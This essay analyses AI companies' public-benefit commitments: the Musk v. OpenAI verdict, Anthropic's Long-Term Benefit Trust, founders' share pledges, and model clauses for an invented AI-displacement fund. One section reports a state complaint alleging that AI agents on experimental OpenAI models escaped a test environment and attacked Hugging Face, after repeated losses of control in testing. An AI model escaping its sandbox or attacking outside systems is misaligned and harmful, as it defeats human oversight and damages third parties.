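Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, arguing that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. Reports of the amount he sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk's claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*,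 2026).

Musk had three years to bring his claim. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI replied that he had known enough much earlier. Before trial, the judge had refused to dismiss the case as too late because Musk's account, if true, would mean he had sued in time.

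The result creates a problem for any promise that erodes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that nothing was lost, because the nonprofit still had control and would receive all the surplus. By the time the loss was plain, OpenAI could say that the change had begun years earlier. A time limit on lawsuits protects companies from stale complaints and makes sense for a single event such as a sale, but it works badly for a commitment meant to last fifty years.

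A drafter could deal with this by requiring directors to publicly certify every year that the company has kept each term. A false certificate would be a new breach with its own deadline for suing. The law already treats public officials more generously than donors, and California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The verdict left that argument undecided too. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he wins there, the first issue will be whether he sued in time. Anyone who gives money to an AI nonprofit because of its stated purpose should get a signed agreement that states the purpose and gives them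 the right to sue.

### California's complaint

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI within about a year of declining to object to its restructuring. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators full details.

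The attorney general relies on two laws, the unfair-competition statute and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, which lets officials ask a court to end a condition that harms the community. The attorney general wants an order to remove the danger, an injunction and civil penalties. Neither law is about charities, and both would apply to a company that had never promised to benefit anyone.

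This choice probably reflects how hard the special promise would be to enforce. The rule in OpenAI's charter governs what directors may consider in safety decisions, so the state would need evidence of their reasons to prove a breach. The directors may not have discussed the tests at all, and Not for Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. Under the general laws, the state can focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public. A benefit commitment would be easier to enforce if it also required particular acts, such as reporting every escape to the committee within a day.

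The defendants include the Foundation as well as OpenAI Group. Suing the Foundation makes sense if it controls the business and its committee can stop a dangerous test. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets that the same attorney general is supposed to protect, so the public would be better served if the court made OpenAI Group pay. The Foundation would still bear about a quarter of the cost through its shares.

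## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board, and the founders' pledges

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and also owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board but has no claim on the profits, so any money for the public has to come from a fund that Anthropic owns and from its founders' personal pledges.

### The trustees and their single share

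According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the trust exists to help ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. The company must consider its stockholders' returns, the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

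The trustees choose their own successors, with a majority of those sitting filling each vacancy after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Terms last one year, and a trustee can serve any number of them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees who held four of the five seats when Anthropic filed. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

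Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists it first among their fields of expertise. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and according to the filing they have no authority over strategy or daily management. People who have run large institutions may be good at choosing directors, if they can recognise a candidate who understands the risks.

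Trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but that rule alone would not stop the founders from donating to an organisation that a trustee runs. Shah and Fontaine both lead nonprofits, which depend on donors, and Anthropic's founders are about to become some of the largest donors in the world. This is not improper, but a drafter should require trustees to disclose such gifts and stay out of decisions that affect the donor.

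The trust's power comes from one share of Class T stock. Under the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four. In early October 2026, however, loops counted only three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. The seventh seat, which belonged to the trust, had been empty since a resignation in May. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the rest. Zinner's chart of the new structure also shows an extra approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. Without that approval, the trustees could be sure of only three of the seven seats. A drafter who wants a trust to have a majority should say what happens to its votes while a seat is empty.

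### A trust without beneficiaries

Legally, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which has a stated purpose but no beneficiaries and does not have to be charitable. Judges traditionally refused to enforce most such trusts because nobody could hold the trustees to their duties. The few exceptions included trusts for looking after a grave or a pet. The Uniform Trust Code allows purpose trusts but stops enforcing them after 21 years. Delaware has no such limit, so a purpose trust there can last as long as a charitable one.

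Anthropic could hardly have used a charitable trust for this role, because such a trust must have only charitable purposes, and these trustees have to consider stockholders' returns as well as the public benefit.

Because of this choice, the attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts, has no routine role. A judge also could not simply use cy-près, which applies to charitable gifts, to substitute a similar purpose if the trust's became obsolete. Adapting the trust depends mainly on the people its terms authorize to change it.

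Delaware lets the trust document name who can enforce a purpose trust, and a court can appoint someone if it names nobody. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company and some long-term stockholders could enforce this one. Neither is well placed to act for the public. If the trustees neglected their duties, a board on which they had chosen most of the directors would decide whether the company sued them. The largest outside stockholders are Amazon, with 14.6% after the share sale, and Google, with 13.4%, and both also supply Anthropic with computing power. They would have a strong reason to sue if the trustees cared too little about profit, but less reason if the neglect harmed only the public.

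A better arrangement would name an independent enforcer, such as a university or a retired judge, and pay the enforcer's legal costs. *The Windfall Clause* suggests something similar for charities.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It cited the stockholders' right to enforce the trust and their power to change or abolish it. The right to enforce is less worrying, because it lets stockholders hold trustees to the existing terms but not write new ones. The power to abolish the trust could make every other protection ineffective, depending on how large a majority it required.

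A summary on Longterm Wiki describes two ways to change the trust under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. One relied on 75% of the founders' voting shares, and the other required 85% of all voting power. By September 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no way in it to override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, so loops concluded that any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

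Anthropic made the agreement public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits to the filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no financial value and carries a vote only on certain matters. According to Rijo, employees who go to work for a rival lose this stock.

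The trust is a better safeguard against impatient investors than against the founders. Many employees probably joined because of the company's mission, but they also work for the founders and own shares whose value depends on the company's success. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If Anthropic's trustees ever replaced its directors to stop something profitable, the employees might well take the founders' side.

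Some power to override the trustees is still useful because they choose their own successors, so a group of bad trustees could otherwise stay in control forever. But the people with this power include the managers whom the trust is supposed to check. An override could instead require a court to find that the trustees had failed in their duties, or take effect only after a year to give the public time to object.

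### The founders' share

Public investors have very little say. A single Class F share, which belongs to a limited liability company (LLC) owned by seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. All the ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, and issuing more of them does not change the split. The founders therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of any vote.

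Most of the founders in the LLC must agree to direct the share's votes. The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Four people can direct 50.1% of the votes when all seven are members, and two can when only three are left.

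Linking the share to living people avoids the problem of the Barnes Foundation, whose founder tried to control it forever. The trust has no end date, so it would still elect most of the board after the founders had gone. Until then, either the trust's directors or the founders could block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company, which normally requires the approval of both the board and the stockholders.

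Popular AI argues that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also concentrates authority over AI in a few people. Both are true, and the concentration of authority matters more if the founders' judgement gets worse with age or power. Anthropic's case for the structure rests partly on the trust, but the trust is weakest when the founders and their employees agree.

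### The 80% pledges

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This benefit commitment is separate from the trust and comes from individuals rather than the company.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven own about 10% of the company, so their pledges cover about 8%. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the pledged shares were worth about $120 billion, not far below the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that existing pledges and its new fund would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 8%, which leaves roughly 7% for other pledges, presumably mostly from employees.

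As far as is publicly known, the founders have promised a percentage but have not named recipients or a deadline. American courts often enforce charitable pledges, but an unnamed charity would struggle to show that it had given something in return or relied on the money. If a founder died before giving the shares away, the founder's will would determine who received them.

Even the percentage is ambiguous. If a founder sold 100 million shares to buy property and start other companies, then gave away 80% of what was left, charities would receive 112 million shares instead of 192 million, a difference of about $7 billion. It is also unclear whether a pledge by "each co-founder" would include Ben Mann. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the filing leaves him out of the LLC, while the company says it is still fair to call him a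 co-founder.

"Give away" is just as loose. A founder could transfer the shares to a private foundation, appoint its board and choose every grant. Another could use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The law sets no deadline for spending that money, so the founder could keep the pledge without any operating charity receiving money.

Class F removes what would normally be the founders' strongest reason to delay, which is that giving away ordinary shares also gives away votes, and with them control. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. The seven would then own about 0.2% of the company and direct 50.1% of the votes.

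Founders also have reason to wait because selling tens of billions of dollars of stock quickly could push down the price, and charities might not be able to spend so much well. But a founder could deal with both problems by signing a contract now that transfers shares to several named charities over ten years and lets them decide when to sell. The contract would still hold if the founder had a change of heart or died. Seven founders choosing separately might also support a wider range of causes than one giant foundation, though people who started a company together may have similar tastes.

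### Control and money

| Arrangement | Control | Claim on the company's value | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects four of seven directors | None | No end date; founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Founders' LLC (Class F) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| Founders' pledges | None for the public | About 8% of the shares | Each founder decides when and to whom to give |
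| Public Benefit Fund (Class N) | None | About 5% of the shares | Anthropic controls it; the board may add shares |

The trust's power to elect the board would not by itself share any gains. If Anthropic earned $2 trillion in a year, the trust would be entitled to none of it. Anthropic's directors could vote to give some of the money away, but they would have to weigh stockholders' interests and could not simply hand over the profits. The Windfall Clause would take 8.5% of that $2 trillion. The founders' pledges would cover a fixed 8% of the company, while the clause's share would rise at higher profits.

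A claim on the gains does not bring control either. The fund owns 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $75 billion at the November price, but they have no vote on general matters. (OpenAI also has Class N stock, but that stock appoints its directors.) Charities that receive shares may not get to vote them. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in the filing that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock.

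This is a reasonable bargain for a charity that only wants to pay for malaria nets, but a worse one for the public, whose interest in AI goes beyond money. People who could lose their jobs or be harmed by a dangerous model need someone on the board who will speak up before the damage happens, and a grant afterwards is a poor substitute.

EconoTimes reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. Anthropic defends the design as flexible. It has also started to publish evidence about its performance in a *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to issue every year. The report measures Anthropic's progress against five goals, including that everyone shares the benefits of AI, and ends with a commentary by the trustees. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report only every two years, and only to its stockholders,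 so Anthropic reports more than the law requires. However, it chose the goals and the evidence itself, and missing a goal gives nobody a right to payment.

The trust has one indirect influence over the money. It elects most of the board, which decides whether to add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for each 50% rise in the company's value. If the baseline were close to the November value of roughly $1.5 trillion, the first addition would be worth about $45 billion. Anthropic could make each addition automatic unless both the directors and the trustees agreed in writing to skip it. The trustees would then have a direct say over the public's share, and the founders would have to explain to them why the public should get less.

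## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write the clauses

Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of a company's public purpose comes when the purpose becomes costly. Anthropic's arrangements are too new to have faced that test in public, but most of the older commitments have, some several times.

| Case | What went out of date | Who could change the terms | On what grounds | Who reviewed the change | What happened |
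|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's gifts | Slavery ended | A court | The purpose succeeded before the money ran out | A court official, then the judges | Schools for freed people got most of the money |
| Buck Trust | The money outgrew one county | A court | Illegality, impossibility or impracticability | A trial judge | The county limit stayed and the trustee left |
| Barnes Foundation | Income no longer covered costs | A court | Only a move seemed able to save the gallery | A judge, with the attorney general on the trustees' side | The gallery moved to Philadelphia |
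| Franklin's funds | Apprentices disappeared | Managers, courts and finally governments | Nobody could borrow; later, the end date arrived | State judges | Boston lent little, but both cities got a payout |
| London parish charities | Poor residents moved away | Parliament | Greater need elsewhere in London | Parliament | A common fund for the whole city |
| Ottoman waqfs | Trade routes, rents and lending rates changed | The manager, often only once | The founder's list | A local judge | Evasion, mostly to insiders' advantage |
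| Egyptian waqfs | Family shares shrank and purposes aged | A minister, from 1953 | None needed | Nobody independent | The state took the farmland and controlled the income |
| Indian waqfs | Records fell behind | Parliament | Mismanagement and disputed land | The Supreme Court, which has not finished | Judges suspended some provisions |
| OpenAI | The profit cap put off investors | Its directors | The need for capital | Two attorneys general | Shares replaced the claim on surplus profit |
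| Anthropic | Nothing yet | Founders and employees (trust); the company (fund) | The company's own judgement (fund) | The company's board (fund) | Untested |

Few of these founders foresaw the change that overtook them, and more detail would not have helped much. Hurrem Sultan's deed for the Jerusalem soup kitchen was 49 pages long but left out the money changer.

The reviewer's interests seem to predict the outcome better than the stated grounds. The judges in the Jackson, Buck and Franklin cases had nothing to gain, and the money stayed in charity and fairly close to its purpose, although this took years. In Egypt, one government wrote the rules, applied them and received the land. The Barnes and OpenAI cases fall in between. The attorneys general had no claim on the money, but the one in Pennsylvania supported a new museum for Philadelphia, and California's agreement with OpenAI repeatedly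 mentions the state's economy.

Ten cases cannot prove this, and they are not a fair sample. Historians mostly write about endowments that ended up in court or in a ministry, because a trust that its trustees quietly improved leaves little to write about.

The AI commitments also differ from the others because their founders are still in business and would profit from a lenient reading of their own promises.

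### An invented fund

Suppose in 2027 a company gives shares worth $10 billion to a new charitable trust for people who lose work because of AI, and promises more if its profits ever reach windfall size. Seven trustees run the trust, and none may work for the company or own its shares. The trust and its clauses are invented, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to a particular state's law.

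Its first clause ranks the purposes:

> The trustees shall use the fund (a) to help people who have lost paid work because of AI to find other work; (b) if that purpose cannot use the money, to support people whose earnings AI has reduced; and (c) if neither purpose can, to relieve poverty anywhere. The company makes this gift because people harmed by AI should share its gains. Nothing shall return to the company or its shareholders.

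A clause like this would have let Jackson's trustees turn to a new purpose after abolition without a lawsuit, and let Buck's trustees spend a surplus outside Marin. Magallanes notes that trust documents rarely show whether the founder had a general charitable intention, and that this leads to litigation. The sentence about the company's reason and the ban on returning money both address that omission.

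The idea of a last-resort purpose comes from the waqf, whose income went to the poor when all else failed. That purpose should be one that nearly any government would tolerate. New York Community Trust (2024) traces cy-près to the Reformation, when England outlawed certain Catholic masses and hundreds of trusts that paid for them needed new purposes.

Trustees who would rather fight poverty might decide too quickly that retraining "cannot absorb the money". The clause therefore needs to state how much must be spent on retraining, such as one year's median wage for each person who qualifies, before any money moves down the list.

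It also needs a rule against relabelling. Before Anthropic announced its fund, it had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. If a fund took over a commitment like that, the company would save money and workers would get nothing extra. The terms should stop the fund from paying for anything the company has already promised. They should also not count discounts on the company's own AI as payments, since Anthropic describes its discounts for nonprofits as partly commercial.

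### Measures that carry their own replacement

O'Keefe and colleagues list six requirements for the formula that sets what a company owes. Anyone should be able to check it easily. The amount should grow with the world economy and be large enough for the problems it is meant to address. The company should pay a little as it approaches a windfall, should always gain by earning more, and should stay competitive with companies that have not signed.

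These requirements conflict, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not rank them. A percentage is easy to check, but nobody can agree in advance how much displaced workers will need, so a formula that tries to be adequate becomes harder to check. A payment large enough to replace lost wages could also leave the company weaker than its rivals. For a promise that must last decades, ease of checking probably deserves priority, because an inadequate payment that arrives every year is better than an adequate one that the parties spend decades disputing.

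The invented fund defines its main measure like this:

> "World output" means the World Bank's figure at market exchange rates. If the Bank stops publishing it, the trustees shall use whichever published series matched it most closely over the previous ten years.

Naming the exchange rate settles a dispute that could be worth more than $150 billion to a company with $2 trillion in profit. Anyone can apply the replacement rule with a spreadsheet. But the rule does not help if the Bank keeps publishing a figure that no longer describes the economy. The trustees would then need a court or a separate power to change the measure.

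Even an ordinary phrase like "the company's value" needs the same care. Anthropic's board may add shares to its fund when the company's value rises by 50%. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the addition as depending on growth in the value of the shares, which is a different test. If a company worth $1.5 trillion bought a rival worth $750 billion and paid in new shares, its total value would rise by 50% while each share stayed worth about the same. The board could then add shares under the first test but not under the second.

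O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest excusing a company from further payments once its taxes and payments under the clause together pass a reasonable threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% of profit, and a company with $2 trillion in profit pays 45% in tax. It would owe the fund at most 5%, or $100 billion, instead of $170.8 billion. If its home government then raised the tax to 50%, the company would owe the fund nothing, and money meant for people everywhere would go to one treasury. A drafter who wants to offer tax relief should let it cancel no more than half the payment.

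### Grounds for changing the purpose

American community foundations already have a standard clause for this. Under the rules of the IRS, the American tax authority, a foundation that wants to count as a single charity must give its governing body the power to change a donor's restriction that, in the body's sole judgement, has become "unnecessary, incapable of fulfillment, or inconsistent with the charitable needs" of the area. The governing body must also be able to replace a trustee for breach of duty. In a companion ruling, the IRS adds that the governing body must commit itself to using these powers in the best interests of the trust, so it cannot let an obsolete restriction stand. Long Island Community Foundation's *Templates for Flexibility* notes that a single charity also files one tax return for all its funds, which lowers costs.

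An AI company could get all this without drafting its own clauses by giving its shares to a community foundation. The foundation would then hold the variance power that the San Francisco Foundation nearly used on Buck's money. But a fund for people everywhere has no "area served", and the third ground is very broad, because almost any restriction is inconsistent with somebody's greater need.

The invented fund uses narrower grounds:

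> The trustees may replace purpose (a) only if it has become unlawful, or if fewer than 1,000 people have qualified for help in each of three consecutive years. They may not replace it on the ground that the money would do more good elsewhere. The trustees may use this power more than once.

The last sentence avoids the Ottoman problem of a manager who had already used the only change he was allowed. The headcount would have caught the decline of Franklin's loans in Boston, but it could also reward neglect, because trustees who wanted a new purpose could make the forms so unpleasant that nobody completed them. An outside auditor should therefore count everyone eligible, including people who gave up or never applied.

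Listing foreseen problems in a trust's terms can make it harder for a court to change those terms later. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, which the Maine Legislature has enacted, lets a court change a trust's terms because of circumstances the founder did not anticipate, following the founder's probable intention as far as practicable. If the document lists a problem, someone may argue that the founder anticipated it and chose to do nothing more. The fund's terms should therefore say that the list does not limit any court's powers.

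The terms should also call the fund's investment rules a means to its purpose, not part of it. According to JD Supra, it is hard to see a practical difference between deviation and cy-près even when a court is lifting a simple rule limiting a trust to insured bank accounts and government securities.

### Who proposes, who decides and who objects

At the Barnes hearings, the only official with the legal authority to oppose the trustees had already sided with them. At OpenAI, almost the same directors sat on both sides of the agreement that replaced the cap. The invented fund separates these roles:

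> Only the trustees may propose a change of purpose, and four of the seven must vote for it. They shall publish the proposal and their reasons. The change takes effect after 90 days unless the enforcer or the attorney general objects, in which case a court shall decide. The company may give evidence but has no vote.

The *enforcer* is a person or institution that the fund pays but does not choose. A group of universities in different countries could appoint the enforcer. The attorney general keeps the usual powers.

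The best argument against creating such a post comes from Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody, and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. They worry that guardians may do too much, harming both investors and the mission, whereas critics usually worry that guardians will do too little.

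The main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board worked quietly alongside Unilever for about two decades after 2000. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

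Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, after which many of its safety-minded researchers eventually left. They think a *kill switch*, such as the stockholders' power to override Anthropic's trust, reduces this risk but also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

Their warning about people who answer to nobody is good, but the evidence for it is thin. They found only three companies of this kind, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It is also hard to tell whether the researchers who left OpenAI did more or less for safety elsewhere. The invented enforcer has far less room to overreach. It can delay a change and ask a judge to stop it, but it cannot dismiss a chief executive or cancel a licence. The fund has no investors to hold a kill switch, so a court should be able to replace an enforcer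 who neglects or abuses the job.

### An illustration with seven trustees

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to choose between four and five votes. Suppose each trustee has a 20% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and corrupt trustees vote for any attempt to hijack the fund. Suppose also that each trustee has a 70% chance of recognising a reform the fund needs.

Requiring five votes instead of four lowers the share of hijacks that succeed from 3.3% to 0.5%. It also lowers the share of needed reforms that pass from 87% to 65%.

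The next version of the example adds a 10% chance that one outsider gains control of all seven seats. In effect, this happened when Egypt's government let a minister redirect waqf income, and it could happen at a charity whose trustees all depend on the company. The hijack risk is then at least 10% under any voting rule, because the outsider has all seven votes. The final version adds an enforcer who stops 80% of hijacks and wrongly stops 10% of good reforms.

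| Rule | Hijack succeeds, independent trustees | Hijack succeeds, with the outsider risk | Needed reform passes, if no outsider is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four votes | 3.3% | 13.0% | 87% |
| Five votes | 0.5% | 10.4% | 65% |
| Four votes and an enforcer | 0.7% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Five votes and an enforcer | 0.1% | 2.1% | 58% |

When an outsider might take over, requiring four votes with an enforcer is safer than requiring five votes without one, and it lets more reforms through. With an enforcer, requiring a fifth vote reduces the hijack risk by only half a percentage point, but it lowers the share of reforms that pass by 21 points. The clause therefore requires four votes.

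The result depends on the outsider not controlling the enforcer. If an outsider who controlled the trustees also controlled the enforcer half the time, the hijack risk under four votes would rise from 2.6% to 6.6%. The enforcer should therefore have a different appointer from the trustees, and preferably live in a different country.

Trustees can also vote again. If the two votes were independent, two attempts under the five-vote rule would pass 88% of reforms and 0.9% of hijacks, better on both counts than one attempt under the four-vote rule. But a trustee who missed the need for a reform in March will probably miss it in September too. The calculation mainly shows that a failed vote should never prevent the trustees from trying again.

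### Notice or veto

Notice helps only if the recipient can act in time. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of major changes at OpenAI. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's early 2026 charter gave its trust only five days' notice of certain major transactions, although the trust could block a change to the company's stated public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation can veto both kinds of change.

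Fried and Reiter also found that on some matters Anthropic's board might need the votes of 61% of its directors, or of one director chosen by investors. On those matters, the trust's majority of four directors out of seven, or 57%, could have blocked a decision but not made one alone. Anyone negotiating board seats should first work out whether their share of the votes would meet such thresholds.

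A drafter can choose between notice and veto by asking what happens if the recipient does nothing. After a notice the change goes ahead, whereas without a required consent it stops. The invented fund gives the enforcer only notice of grants and staffing, and reserves consent for a short list:

> An agreement that (a) releases the company from a payment, (b) transfers more than a tenth of the fund to the company or a government, or (c) changes this clause takes effect only once the enforcer consents or a court approves it. Until then the fund shall keep paying under its existing terms.

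Item (a) covers agreements between the parties, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft made to remove the AGI clause. The last sentence keeps payments going during a dispute. Without it, a lawsuit could freeze the fund for as long as Jackson's trustees waited.

People with a veto can trade it for favors. An enforcer might approve a bad deal in return for a grant to its own university, or a state might ask for jobs in return for its approval. The terms should require the enforcer to publish reasons based only on the fund's purposes, and should bar those who appoint the enforcer from receiving grants.

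Investors can also pressure a company without a vote. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) calls designs like OpenAI's and Anthropic's "aligned structuring". Fried and Reiter cite his point that investors who provide money in stages can press a company to give safety a lower priority. A fund that receives its money in yearly instalments would face the same kind of pressure from its donor, so the invented company hands over all $10 billion of shares at the start.

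### A payout floor and an end date

Nothing in the OpenAI Foundation's published conditions says how much it must give away, and Rosenwald's fund shows how a deadline can force the question. The invented fund combines a floor with a deadline:

> The trustees shall spend each gift within 25 years of receiving it. In the first year they shall spend at least 1/25 of its value, in the second at least 1/24 of what remains, and so on.

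The floor starts at 4%, reaches 10% in the sixteenth year and 100% in the last, and nobody has to forecast returns. If the shares earned 5% a year, spending on the first gift would start at $400 million and rise by 5% a year to about $1.3 billion.

The same rule would have required the OpenAI Foundation, with $167 billion, to spend $6.7 billion in its first year, before it had the staff to spend the money well. A new fund should be able to postpone up to three years of payments if it later pays them in full. A sudden rise in the share price would cause a similar problem, so the trustees could apply the fractions to the fund's average value over three years.

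A deadline forces the trustees to sell the company's shares eventually, perhaps at a bad time. It also prevents the fund from becoming a permanent institution, which some people would regret. But without a deadline, the decision to close the fund would be left to people not yet born, whose salaries would depend on keeping it open.

Regular payments may also protect the fund politically. Kuran argues that because earlier rulers had left waqfs alone, later rulers found it harder to take them. Unlike a waqf, a fund has no sacred status, but a million people who receive money from it every year would probably object if a government took it.

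### Duties that pass to successors

Franklin did not say who should replace Boston's selectmen as managers. The invented fund says what happens when an office or a company is reorganised:

> These duties bind the company and anyone who acquires it, most of its assets, or the technology that earned most of its revenue in the previous year. The company shall not complete such a sale until the buyer has signed this agreement, and the company remains liable until a court finds that the buyer can pay. If an office named here ceases to exist, the court shall name whoever does most of that office's work.

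The buyer has to sign because a contract does not usually bind someone who never agreed to it. Continuing liability guards against a spin-off like the one that ended Unilever's exposure to Ben & Jerry's. If an AI company moved its obligations into a weak subsidiary, the fund could still claim against the parent.

The definition of technology refers to revenue because names like "frontier model" will date quickly. But this definition would miss the sale of valuable technology that had not yet earned anything, and a court would struggle to set damages in that case. The company could promise the fund a fixed share of the price of any technology sold for more than $1 billion, so nobody would have to guess its future profits. The fund would still recover too little if the technology proved to be worth more than its price.

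### Proposals that conflict

Some advice from trust law and AI governance conflicts, so one document cannot follow all of it. Morley and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the stockholder majority needed to override Anthropic's trust grows over time, because the company will gain experience and its more powerful technology will need firmer commitments. Mill wanted the protection of founders' terms to weaken with age, because founders cannot see far ahead.

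The two are compatible if they apply to different clauses. Morley and colleagues were protecting a check on a company's power, which becomes more important as the company grows. Mill was discussing what a charity's money should pay for, and a founder's judgment about that becomes less reliable every decade. In the invented fund, the ban on returning money to the company and the enforcer's powers should become harder to change over time, while the purposes should become easier to change. A change of purpose could need five votes for the first ten years, when the purpose is unlikely to be obsolete, and four after that.

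It is also hard to decide whether the same people should hold both the money and the control. Under Anthropic's filing, its non-voting Class N shares generally convert into voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner, so giving them to an independent charity could also give the charity votes. But Fried and Reiter observe that OpenAI's directors can steer the Foundation's wealth to causes they favour, so any profit they give up for safety leaves them less to give away. The invented fund's trustees would face the same temptation to favour profit over safety if they also elected the company's directors. A separate body with no financial stake, like Anthropic's trust, should elect them instead, even though the fund would then lose its direct influence.

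Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, since rivals will take up whatever a careful company abandons. That objection is strong against a promise to slow down but much weaker against a gift of shares, because the gift reduces existing shareholders' stakes without making the company's next model slower to build or more expensive to sell.
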